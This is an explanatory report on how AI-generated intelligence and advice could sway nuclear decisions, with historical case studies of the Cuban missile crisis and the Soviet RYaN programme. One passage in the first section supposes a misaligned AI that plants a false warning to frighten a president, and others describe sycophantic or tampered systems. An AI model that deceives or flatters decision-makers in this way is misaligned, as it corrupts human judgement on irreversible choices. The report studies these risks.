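# AI manipulation of leaders and advisers in nuclear crises

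## How leaders reach nuclear decisions and where an AI could sway them

An artificial intelligence could affect the use of nuclear weapons without being connected to them. People give nuclear orders based on what they believe about an adversary's plans, the state of their own forces and the time they have left to decide. Software now helps to form those beliefs. If it creates false ones, by accident or by someone's design, a leader may act on them. A promise that a human will always make the final decision, such as the one Presidents Biden and Xi gave in November 2024, does not prevent this.

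A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and leaders think those weapons could be used. Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through honest or dishonest communication. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, so that they judge worse than they otherwise would. For example, a general who wins a president over with a doctored photograph rather than sound arguments has manipulated the president.

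### Who decides and who advises

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president may consult military advisers but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

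If radars or satellites picked up an apparent attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, who would describe and assess the attack. The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, would then explain the options for retaliation. The president would choose from a book of prepared war plans or, if there was time, ask for an alternative. Nobody can call back a launch order, and Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that land-based missiles would fire about two minutes after an order for immediate launch.

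Other states divide the work differently. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states, several of which publish very little about their procedures.

| State | Who gives the order | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Advisers, if the president consults them; none has a veto |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff, who help prepare the authorisation |
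| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Probably senior ministers, if time allows |
| France | President | Nobody whom the president must consult |
| China | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | Possibly the Communist Party's top leadership committee |
| India | Prime minister | Senior ministers and the national security adviser |
| Pakistan | A committee under the prime minister | Ministers and service chiefs, who seek consensus but can decide by majority |
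| Israel | Prime minister | Probably at least the defence minister |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Possibly a few senior officers |

A constitutional amendment in late 2025 has since given Pakistan's army chief full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). An article in Asia Times objected that the prime minister still chairs the authority that decides on nuclear use. The two accounts can both be right, because a civilian can chair that authority while the people who run the arsenal answer to a general. For anyone interested in influence, the general's command may matter more.

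When a group makes the decision, an outside influence has more people to win over, but this offers less protection if they all read the same briefing.

The safeguards further down the chain of command, such as codes, sealed cards and two-person rules, are there to confirm that an order is genuine and to stop anyone from launching without one. They do not test whether the leader who gave the order believed something true. People who receive an order have some room to resist it. Lewis and Tertrais mention a US submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime. During a crisis, though, such an order would not look out of place, and a president who had been misled would pass every check.

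### From raw intelligence to a set of options

Leaders rarely see raw intelligence, such as intercepted calls, satellite photographs and agents' reports, which means little until someone interprets it. They mostly receive judgements based on it. An estimate is an intelligence service's written judgement of what another state can do or intends to do. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate.

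A National Intelligence Estimate is slow to produce. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the process, a senior official, a military leader or the chair of a congressional committee requests an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, starts one itself. The council writes terms of reference, which set the questions and say who will draft the answers, and sends them to the agencies for comment. One or more analysts then write a draft. Senior officials from all the intelligence agencies go through it together, which can take a long time according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, and the heads of the agencies consider the result. The president and a few cabinet members and advisers also receive a daily summary, the President's Daily Brief, which the government's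 page *What is the PDB?* traces back to 1946.

The options reach the president through a separate process. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, lists planning and situation monitoring among the five functions of US nuclear command. Monitoring covers information on forces, possible targets and events abroad. Planners write and revise the plans for using the weapons. They have to make assumptions about what weapons the enemy has and how it would fight, so an estimate can shape the options years before a president sees them.

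At every step, someone decides what information to collect, which interpretation to prefer, what to leave out of a two-page summary, and which options to print. Whoever makes these choices influences the leader's decision, even without giving advice, and so does software that makes them.

### Minutes or days

People usually picture a nuclear decision as launch on warning, in which a leader fires after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Long-range missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Detecting the missiles, conferring with advisers and carrying out the launch would use up much of that time. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Michael Hayden,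 a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

Most crises would give leaders more time to decide. A nuclear war might grow out of a conventional war in Europe or begin with a limited attack. A president could then wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines at sea might survive a strike on US territory. The president might also be considering a first strike, a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons. The United States has never ruled that out. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in cases like these.

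A leader with ten minutes to decide has no time for a conversation that would change anyone's mind about an adversary, and has to rely on the screens, the printed plans and beliefs formed long before. When a crisis lasts several days, advisers can argue, request new assessments or consult a chatbot. The extra time creates more openings for bad influence, but also more chances for other people to notice it.

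### Three places where an AI can enter

Decision-support software gathers, summarises or ranks information and options for decision-makers. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. But he thought indirect integration was "all but certain", through conventional weapons, sensors and information networks whose output reaches the leaders who would make that decision. He particularly worried that these leaders might not know AI had shaped the information they saw. The potential audience for AI output is large. Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using the department's GenAI.mil service by June 2026.

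AI could also sway leaders through intelligence analysis, where its use has changed quickly. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said that all of the agency's analytic platforms would have AI "coworkers" within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026), but that these would not do the thinking for analysts (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Two months later, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, warned that machine-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that analysts who pass such work on may spread an illusion of understanding.

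The remaining way an AI could sway a decision is through personal advice, when a leader or close adviser asks a chatbot. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that the senior minority members of two House committees had asked for a briefing on the president's use of AI to inform military operations. A chatbot's answer can reach the president without passing through anyone else, whereas an intelligence estimate first passes through every intelligence agency.

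Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He is asking for provenance, a record of where information came from and what was done to it. Disclosure would be easier to arrange for formal assessments than for private chats.

### Four causes of bad influence

Suppose a president's staff reads in an AI-written summary that an enemy missile brigade has left its barracks with nuclear warheads, when in fact the brigade has not moved. The false statement could have four quite different causes, but the staff would read the same sentence in each case.

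A false warning from an AI could be an honest error. The best-known false alarm of this sort, which involved no modern AI, happened in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook unusual sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve more than five missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI could improve warning systems and so give leaders more time, or could add false alarms that are harder to explain. Nuclear crises are rare, so there is little data to train on, and a system trained on other kinds of crisis might misread the signals of a nuclear one.

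An AI could sway a decision through sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they want. For example, if an official who already suspects an attack asks for signs of one, the system might present an ambiguous truck convoy as a missile brigade.

Tampering could skew an AI's advice to leaders. The company or government that controls the system might have instructed or trained it to slant its answers, or an adversary might have corrupted the data it reads. Shanahan expects adversaries to use faked audio or video of leaders, and disinformation written to distort the indicators that warning staff watch.

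Or the system could be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It might have produced the false sentence because frightening the president served those aims.

An honest error is not manipulation, however much damage it does. Tampering with an AI usually counts as manipulation because the people responsible are using the AI to deceive others, but tampering that only makes a system crash is sabotage. A misaligned AI manipulates people if it deceives them or exploits their fear to get its way. If it used only true statements and fair arguments, it would be persuading them, even though its aims were wrong.

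It makes sense to keep sycophancy apart from manipulation, although flattery exploits a weakness and a strict reading of the definition might include it. With sycophancy, the direction of any mistake comes from the user. An official inclined to caution, for example, would get caution back, with added confidence. Neither the system nor anyone behind it is steering towards a chosen result. This changes if an owner deliberately tunes a system to flatter a leader into a particular choice.

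Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes each of these worse. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to strengthen this bias.

### How far a belief has to move

A simple calculation gives some idea of how far beliefs would have to shift to change a decision. It goes back to *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), a paper from the RAND Corporation, the research institute where much of American nuclear theory began.

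A leader can strike now or wait. Let p be the chance, as the leader sees it, that the enemy is about to strike. Let A be the expected loss if the leader strikes first, and B the loss if the leader waits and the enemy hits. Assume that waiting costs nothing when no attack comes. Striking then costs A, and waiting costs p × B on average. Striking looks better once p × B is larger than A, which is to say once

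p > A / B

With A = 60 and B = 100 the threshold is 0.6. The units do not matter, only the ratio.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". His more general version includes C, the loss from waiting when no attack comes, which makes the threshold (A − C) / (B − C). Defeat in a limited war, lost allies or an uprising at home could raise C, and a higher C makes striking easier to justify.

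Take a leader who puts p at 0.5 and therefore waits. An adviser, human or machine, could reverse the choice in several ways.

| What the leader comes to believe | Loss from striking | Average loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0.5, A = 60, B = 100 | 60 | 50 | Wait |
| An attack is likelier: p = 0.65 | 60 | 65 | Strike |
| A first strike would work better: A = 45 | 45 | 50 | Strike |
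| Being hit would be worse: B = 130 | 60 | 65 | Strike |
| Peace is costly: C = 25 | 60 | 62.5 | Strike |
| Three small shifts: p = 0.52, A = 55, B = 110 | 55 | 57.2 | Strike |

The last row is the most worrying because no figure in it has changed by more than a tenth, and a staff officer who checked each claim separately might accept all three.

An adviser can also lead a leader to strike by making time seem short, without changing p, A or B. With A = 60, B = 100 and p = 0.65 as before, striking now means a loss of 60 and waiting means an average loss of 65, so striking looks better. But if a satellite pass in an hour will settle whether the enemy is preparing to attack, and no attack can come sooner, the leader can wait for it and strike only if the danger is real. That reduces the average loss to 0.65 × 60 = 39. An adviser who convinces the leader that there is no hour to spare removes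 this option, so the leader compares 60 with 65 again and strikes.

Hiding options has a similar effect. A real leader can disperse bombers, telephone the adversary, or raise the alert level and see what happens. If an adviser leaves these options out, the leader sees only the two choices in the model.

By the same arithmetic, a leader should be hard to sway when striking first gains almost nothing, because A is then close to B and the threshold approaches 1. Ellsberg recommended submarines and mobile or hardened missiles for this reason, since even a confident warning would not justify striking an opponent that had them. If forces are vulnerable, he wrote, striking could look rational on the kind of ambiguous signal that any warning system occasionally produces. Shanahan warns that AI systems able to find submarines and mobile launchers reliably would undermine confidence in retaliation.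 Merely believing that such a system existed would be enough to change a leader's calculation.

Each side's calculation also depends on the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how each side's fear of the other's fear might multiply a small initial chance of attack. A false report that makes leaders in one capital think an attack is more likely may lead them to order an alert, and the alert makes leaders in the other capital think an attack is more likely too.

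Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, applied a related comparison to the American and Soviet arsenals and found no undue incentive to strike first. Another RAND study, Davis (1989), *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that analysts usually put too much emphasis on weapons and their vulnerability, and that a real first strike would more likely come from desperation and fatalism. Leaders under that strain might consider only the worst case and ignore the average. Davis's list of dangerous ideas includes the beliefs that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first, and that striking second is far worse than striking first. In the model, the first two beliefs push p towards 1 and the third widens the gap between A and B. An AI trying to provoke a strike,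 or merely echoing a frightened user, would need to do little more than repeat these ideas.

The model also omits moral restraint and doubt about the figures. Many leaders would refuse to kill millions of people on the basis of a probability, whatever the ratio. Nobody can measure p, and a careful president who hears "65 per cent" may ask how anyone could know that and refuse to take an irreversible step based on it. False precision is dangerous partly because it weakens that doubt. Ellsberg acknowledged that behaviour might be impulsive or that subordinates might act without authority, and described his framework as "at most" a machine for asking useful questions.

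Davis was somewhat optimistic because political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, many seek a range of advice, and staff procedures slow rash judgements. He also thought that well-designed information displays could defuse dangerous ideas as they arose, which is an argument for some kinds of decision support. A leader who consults a chatbot alone, instead of several people who disagree, undermines these habits of government.

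### Fast persuasion and slow distortion

Fast persuasion influences a leader's choice during the hours or days of a crisis. It changes the leader's estimates, the list of options or the apparent deadline shortly before the decision. Slow distortion biases estimates over the months or years before a crisis, and so determines the estimates a leader starts with. Suppose a president will act once the estimated probability of an enemy attack reaches 0.6. If years of reports that the enemy is preparing to attack have left the president's estimate at 0.55, one more bad report may be enough, whereas a president who starts at 0.1 would need a great deal of persuading.

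False claims and shared biases require different defences. The long coordination of a National Intelligence Estimate gives several agencies a chance to catch a single false claim. It protects much less against a bias they all share, which they might develop if their analysts relied on the same few AI models. A crisis that lasts for days is open to both kinds of influence. A launch-on-warning decision leaves almost no time for persuasion, so the leader would interpret a false alarm based on what they already believed.

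## The Cuban missile crisis: how advice changed a president's choices in thirteen days

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them on 28 October. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings with the ExComm, the senior advisers who helped him through the crisis. The tapes let historians follow, sometimes sentence by sentence, how he and his advisers changed their minds.

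### The September estimate

Soviet ships had been carrying weapons to Cuba all summer. On 19 September, the American intelligence agencies approved a special estimate of what the weapons were for, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The analysts concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage", but they thought a submarine base was more likely. They believed either step would depart from Soviet practice and carry a much bigger risk than Moscow had taken before.

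The estimate was right about the size of the risk but wrong about Khrushchev's willingness to take it. A former Kennedy adviser recalled in Time that Soviet officials had lied to Washington, saying that no missiles were going to Cuba. But the estimate depended mostly on an assumption about how Moscow behaved.

John McCone, the CIA's director, looked at the same build-up and expected missiles, because he could not see why the Soviets would install so many anti-aircraft weapons unless they had something to protect. According to a collection of CIA papers at the National Security Archive, McCone was on his honeymoon in France when the agencies approved the estimate, and his deputy, General Marshall Carter, was standing in for him.

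On the evening of 16 October, Kennedy asked Carter, the acting head of the CIA, whether the analysts had thought the missiles would not be valuable enough to the Soviets. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, interjected that they would not improve anything in the strategic balance. Carter repeated Bundy's words and said this was what the analysts had felt. Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* notes that the analysts had written the opposite. The analysts' paper was less than a month old, and nobody in the room corrected Carter's wrong summary of it.

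### From an air strike to a quarantine

Most of the talk at the first meeting that morning was about bombing. In the transcript published by the JFK Library, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested either a quick strike or a build-up of pressure with the allies informed. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, insisted that any strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire and also hit airfields, aircraft and possible warhead stores. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, thought a sudden attack was less likely to provoke the Soviets than a slow public confrontation. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, objected that wide bombing would kill a great many people and invite the Soviets to do the same to Turkey, where the United States had about fifteen Jupiter nuclear missiles.

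By the end of the meeting the president was saying "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles". He left open only how much else to bomb and whether to invade. Bundy asked him whether he had definitely decided against diplomacy.

At the evening meeting, Bundy also said that he had seen charts of Soviet missile ranges for years but did not know how anyone knew the figures were right. Carter cited Soviet test flights that American intelligence had tracked, and material from a spy, the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky. McNamara added that he had spent part of the day trying to prove that the missiles in Cuba were not medium-range, and had failed. The advisers were checking where the evidence came from before the president acted on it.

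McNamara then described a course between diplomacy and attack, in which the United States would blockade Cuba to keep out more offensive weapons and keep the island under open surveillance. He did not think the missiles changed the strategic balance at all, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him they changed it substantially. Kennedy's reason for acting was largely political. He had said publicly the month before that he would not accept such missiles, and he thought doing nothing now would increase the danger.

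Over the next few days the advisers' views shifted in different directions. On 19 October the CIA reported that two missile sites were already operational, which by McNamara's reasoning made a strike much more dangerous. Robert Kennedy objected to a strike on moral grounds, and in his memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), he recalls writing a note that compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Bundy, after a sleepless night, decided in favour of an air strike. Minutes kept by the National Security Council (1962) for 20 October record McNamara arguing for the blockade, and an estimate that Moscow would not try to force its way through.

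Kennedy chose the blockade but called it a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. He also kept the option of an air strike. General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded it, told him that destroying the Soviet-built fighters and bombers as well as the missiles would take 500 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the president ordered the military to be ready to strike from the morning of Monday 22 October. He may have preferred to try the quarantine first because he could not go back to it after bombing.

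### 27 October

On the evening of Friday 26 October, a long private letter arrived from Khrushchev, who hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning, Moscow broadcast a second letter, in which he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy saw at once that most of the world would think this "a very fair trade". The Jupiters were obsolete, and he had wanted them out the year before. Nearly all his advisers opposed the trade because they expected other NATO members to conclude that Washington would sell an ally to protect itself. Bundy told him that this was the "universal assessment" of everyone in government who dealt with the alliance.

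The evidence for that assessment was thin. Rusk admitted that nobody had talked to the Turks. A note in *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis* explains that the State Department had asked the ambassador in Ankara only for his opinion and had not told him to approach the Turkish government. The ambassador was right that the Turks would object, and they publicly rejected the trade that day. But Kennedy repeatedly pointed out that no one had asked how they, or the rest of NATO, would feel about it if the alternative was war.

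The best-known piece of advice in the crisis came that afternoon from Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. The exchange appears in Bundy and Blight's *October 27, 1962* (1987), which contains Bundy's transcripts of the tapes. Kennedy said that the United States would have to take its weapons out of Turkey, since Khrushchev could not back down from a public demand. "I don't agree, Mr. President," Thompson answered. He argued that Khrushchev needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion, and that the terms in Friday's letter would let him do so. The demand about Turkey, he suggested, might be an attempt to get better terms. Robert Kennedy and the president's counsel, Theodore Sorensen, took up the argument. The president agreed to answer Friday's letter, but predicted that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again.

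Scholars disagree about whether Thompson persuaded Kennedy. David Welch and James Blight write in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1987) that Thompson's argument finally won over a reluctant president. The historian Sheldon Stern, who worked from the tapes rather than from Bundy's incomplete transcripts, argues in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* that Kennedy never believed the first offer would be enough and went along largely to placate his advisers. Stern's version fits better with what Kennedy did that evening. Still, Thompson affected what went to Moscow, because the president's letter took up Friday's terms and put off wider questions.

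General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then reported that the Chiefs wanted a major air strike by Monday, followed by an invasion, unless there was clear evidence that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. Soon afterwards the group heard that a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Robert Kennedy's memoir gives the impression that this news came first and led to the reply to Khrushchev, but in the transcript the president had already approved that approach.

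The news had more effect on the advisers than on Kennedy. McNamara reasoned that the United States would keep losing planes and would soon have to launch an all-out attack on Cuba, which would almost certainly lead to an invasion. He thought the Soviets would then probably strike the Jupiters in Turkey, and NATO would have to respond, at the least by attacking Soviet ships or bases on the Black Sea. He wanted to disarm the Jupiters before any of this began. Several people who heard him wondered why they should not simply trade the missiles instead.

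| Who | What moved him on 27 October | What he then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Ground fire at reconnaissance planes | Disarming the Jupiters before a full attack on Cuba; no more limited strikes |
| George Ball, Rusk's deputy | McNamara's account of how war would spread | Accepting the trade, after warning that morning against even raising it with the Turks |
| McCone | The loss of the U-2 | A threatening letter to Khrushchev, with the trade included |
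| Thompson | The loss of the U-2 | Destroying an anti-aircraft site, and still no trade |
| Rusk | Kennedy's insistence on Turkey | A private promise to remove the Jupiters later |
| Kennedy | Thompson, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen | Trying Friday's terms first, with the trade in reserve |

Thompson's second piece of advice gets less attention than his first. He suspected that the Soviets had raised their demands because they took public talk in the West of a trade as a sign that Washington was giving way. He said that forceful action, such as stopping a Soviet ship or destroying an anti-aircraft site, would change their minds, and he knew that attacking a site would kill Russians. Kennedy took his advice about the letter but did not order an attack. He sent the next day's flights without fighter escorts and put off any retaliation, according to the National Security Council's *Summary Record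 of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

That evening he took only eight people into the Oval Office. Rusk suggested telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there could be no public bargain over Turkey but that the president would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. Robert Kennedy delivered the message and warned that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, the ambassador, not Robert Kennedy, brings up Turkey. The president also had Rusk prepare a statement in which the head of the United Nations would propose the trade, so that he could accept it from a neutral party if all else failed. The only evidence for this fallback is Rusk's account, given 25 years later.

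Khrushchev accepted on Sunday morning. Drawing on Soviet records in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded that before he and his colleagues heard about the promise on Turkey, he had told them he was ready to retreat. If they are right, Thompson had understood Khrushchev better than Kennedy had.

### What the advisers did not know

The Joint Chiefs were recommending an invasion without knowing what forces the troops would face. In August the intelligence agencies had judged the Soviet bloc unlikely to station combat units in Cuba, according to a CIA review held by the National Security Archive. During the crisis they thought roughly 10,000 Soviet military personnel were there. The true number, revealed after the Cold War, was about 42,000. These forces had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for battlefield use, and could have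 fired them at an invasion fleet or at troops on the beaches. McNamara learned of the weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992. In the threshold model, this ignorance made the loss from striking first look far smaller than it was.

Kennedy asked at every daily briefing whether the warheads for the larger missiles had arrived. They had, but the CIA did not know. McNamara told the ExComm that, as far as anyone knew, the Soviet submarines off the American coast carried no missiles. He was right, but each submarine had a nuclear torpedo on board. The group also misread the loss of the U-2. One State Department official reasoned that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire on its own, but that a Soviet missile crew would not. In fact, Soviet officers in Cuba had ordered the shootdown without asking Moscow.

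### Explanations of the advisers' influence

The psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe how small groups drop their doubts too early and settle on the leader's view or an emerging consensus. He blamed it for the failed American-backed landing at Cuba's Bay of Pigs in 1961. In his view, Kennedy avoided it in 1962 by having his advisers examine every option and by occasionally leaving the room. Welch and Blight found that the transcript of 27 October supports him. They add that Vice President Lyndon Johnson said little while Kennedy was there and a good deal when he was not, and that some advocates of force may not have said what they thought.

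The argument about NATO fits Janis's account less well. Advisers quickly reached a consensus based on untested evidence, but it went against the president's view. A president with no firm opinion about Turkey would have had little basis for rejecting a "universal assessment".

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy for poor advice that he called multiple advocacy. The leader hears a real debate between advisers who have comparable influence, expertise and information, and enough time to argue, while a neutral manager keeps the debate fair. The first week of the crisis came fairly close to this, because the public did not yet know about the missiles and the group had several days to argue. The 27th did not, because time was short, only Thompson had extensive knowledge of the Soviets, and Bundy was both running the process and arguing against the trade. The decision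 about Turkey then went to a smaller meeting without Taylor, Dillon or McCone.

A more recent theory, in the Belfer Center's *Atomic advice*, is that advisers keep revising their views as the threat changes, while leaders filter the advice by how much it is likely to hurt them politically at home. The theory comes from research on decisions about what nuclear forces to have, which are made more slowly. The first half fits the ExComm well, but the second is harder to judge. Nobody at the meetings on the 27th mentioned the congressional elections, which were less than two weeks away. But Kennedy kept the promise on Turkey secret and misled three former presidents about it hours after the settlement, so he probably cared how the bargain would look.

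Stern goes further than any of these theories and gives most of the credit to Kennedy's own judgement. He thinks the advisers' opposition to the trade only made the president more determined. Taylor, who wanted the air strike, similarly told the other Chiefs that Kennedy was seized with the idea of a trade and "seems to be the only one in favor of it", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. Even Welch and Blight, who credit Thompson, put the odds that the Americans would have gone to war at "next to zero".

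Advice seems to have mattered most in the first week, when it gave Kennedy an alternative to the bombing he had favoured on 16 October. It seems to have mattered less on Saturday 27 October, when he had a settled view of the consequences of a war over Turkey. He had still not ruled out force. That night he called up 24 air reserve squadrons and said that he would bomb the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets kept firing and diplomacy had produced nothing, according to the National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

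### Where one source could have changed the outcome

On the first day McNamara said that if he saw a warhead at a site that could launch it, he would strongly advise against an air attack. A single photograph that seemed to show such a warhead could have decided his advice, whether it was genuine, misread or faked. If analysts had confidently reported that no warheads had reached Cuba, he would have been more inclined to support an attack.

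Kennedy asked Sweeney whether he was certain of destroying all the missiles. Taylor had already told the president that no strike would be completely effective. If a less honest officer had promised that the strike would hit every missile, or a computer program had produced a misleading success rate of 100 percent, one of the strongest objections to bombing would have disappeared.

A source inside the Soviet command could have told Kennedy about the tactical nuclear weapons. That information might have ended all talk of an invasion, or it might have led the Joint Chiefs to ask for a much larger initial attack.

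Nobody else in the room knew enough to check what Thompson said. He and others had already wondered whether hardliners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev. If he had told Kennedy that the hardliners were in charge and wanted a war, the Chiefs' plan for Monday might have looked prudent. Bundy added to Thompson's influence on Saturday evening, when the president came back into the room and asked what the disagreement was. McNamara, Ball and McCone were away drafting letters, and Bundy asked Thompson to explain it.

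The White House also relied on Alexander Fomin, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington whom it was even less able to check. On the Friday, Fomin had clearly offered an American journalist the removal of the missiles in exchange for a US promise not to invade. Khrushchev's letter was much vaguer. McNamara reread it on Saturday, called it "twelve pages of—of fluff" and could not find an offer to remove anything. The ExComm used Fomin's version to supply the missing terms, but historians who later worked with Soviet records found no sign that Moscow had authorised it. Khrushchev happened to be willing to accept those terms, but the ExComm might also have believed Fomin if he had brought a threat instead.

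## Operation RYaN: the Soviet search for signs of a surprise attack

In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers spent several years collecting evidence to support the fear that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers that President Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war. He made warning of an attack the KGB's top priority, under a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

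The fear had some basis. Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941. Soviet forces were also vulnerable, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. No Soviet bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 per cent of missile submarines were on patrol or in transit.

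The United States was also due to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. The Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. The calculation was wrong because Soviet-bloc sources overstated the missile's range as 2,500 kilometres. Its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow.

The Board's report remained secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive published it after a 12-year fight for its release.

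### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed a computer model in the 1970s to compare the strength of the two sides in the Cold War. Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a history published by the CIA, says the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate was using such a program in early 1981. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model held about 40,000 weighted items. Military and economic specialists had reportedly based these on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, reportedly received the results monthly.

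The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board's report also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and could not tell how much the score affected the Politburo's thinking.

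A score of 45 depended on which items people had chosen and how they had weighted them, though it looked like a measurement. The analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so even a weak Soviet economy seemed to make war more likely. A ratio of strength cannot show whether anyone in Washington wanted a war. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

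### What the stations looked for

The model measured long-term strength, and the KGB relied on its stations abroad to detect an actual attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a list of seven "immediate" and thirteen "prospective" tasks that Moscow sent the London station in February 1983. Officers had to find out how much blood the blood banks held, where officials might take shelter, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. The document comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He and a co-author reproduced only its first page in the original Russian, but files from East Germany and other former Soviet allies support his account of the programme.

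The KGB kept adding to its list of possible indicators. It had filled seven binders by October 1983, and the catalogue had 292 indicators by 1986. An earlier version, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covers five areas. Most of the indicators also have ordinary explanations.

| Area | Examples from the catalogue | What else could explain them |
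|---|---|---|
| Political | Many official cars parked at the White House; officials leaving dinners early | A budget dispute |
| Military | Large exercises; bans on leave | Routine training |
| Intelligence | New codes and ciphers | Routine security |
| Civil defence | Campaigns for blood donors; closure of the largest museums | A hospital shortage; repairs |
| Economic | Mass slaughter of livestock; bank assets moved to Switzerland | Low meat prices; a weak dollar |

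According to the catalogue, museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", so an officer could report a museum's closure as a sign of war even after finding that it really was under repair.

Other indicators, such as the president's sudden move to a bunker or an order to launch missiles, would have been close to proof, but they were also the hardest to observe. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, calculated in its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent. But the gaps were in the most important areas. The Stasi needed better coverage of Western political and military leaders, and had no reliable way to monitor the enemy's strategic nuclear forces.

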